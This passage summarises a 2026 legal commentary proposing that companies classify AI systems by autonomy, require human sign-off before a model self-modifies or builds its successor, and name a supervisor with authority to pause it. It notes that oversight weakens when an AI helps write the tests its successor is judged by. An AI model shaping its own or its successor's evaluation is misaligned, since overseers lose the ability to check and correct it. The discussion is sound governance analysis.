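A 2026 commentary in the National Law Review proposes that companies adopt something similar to the Beijing rule. Companies would classify systems by how independently they operate and require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. A named senior person would answer for each highly autonomous system and have the authority to pause it. The proposal follows financial regulation, under which a brokerage must name the people who supervise its automated trading and can't escape liability by blaming the software.

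This approach has an advantage over rules based on intended use, because a system that can write code or train models would get close attention whatever its official purpose. A named supervisor also has a personal reason to ask what has changed since last month, whether through learning or self-modification. But the value of a signature depends on how well the signer understands the system. According to the commentary, when AI systems build other AI systems, the current system may make the most consequential decisions about the next one. The supervisor could then approve a finished model based on tests that its predecessor helped write.
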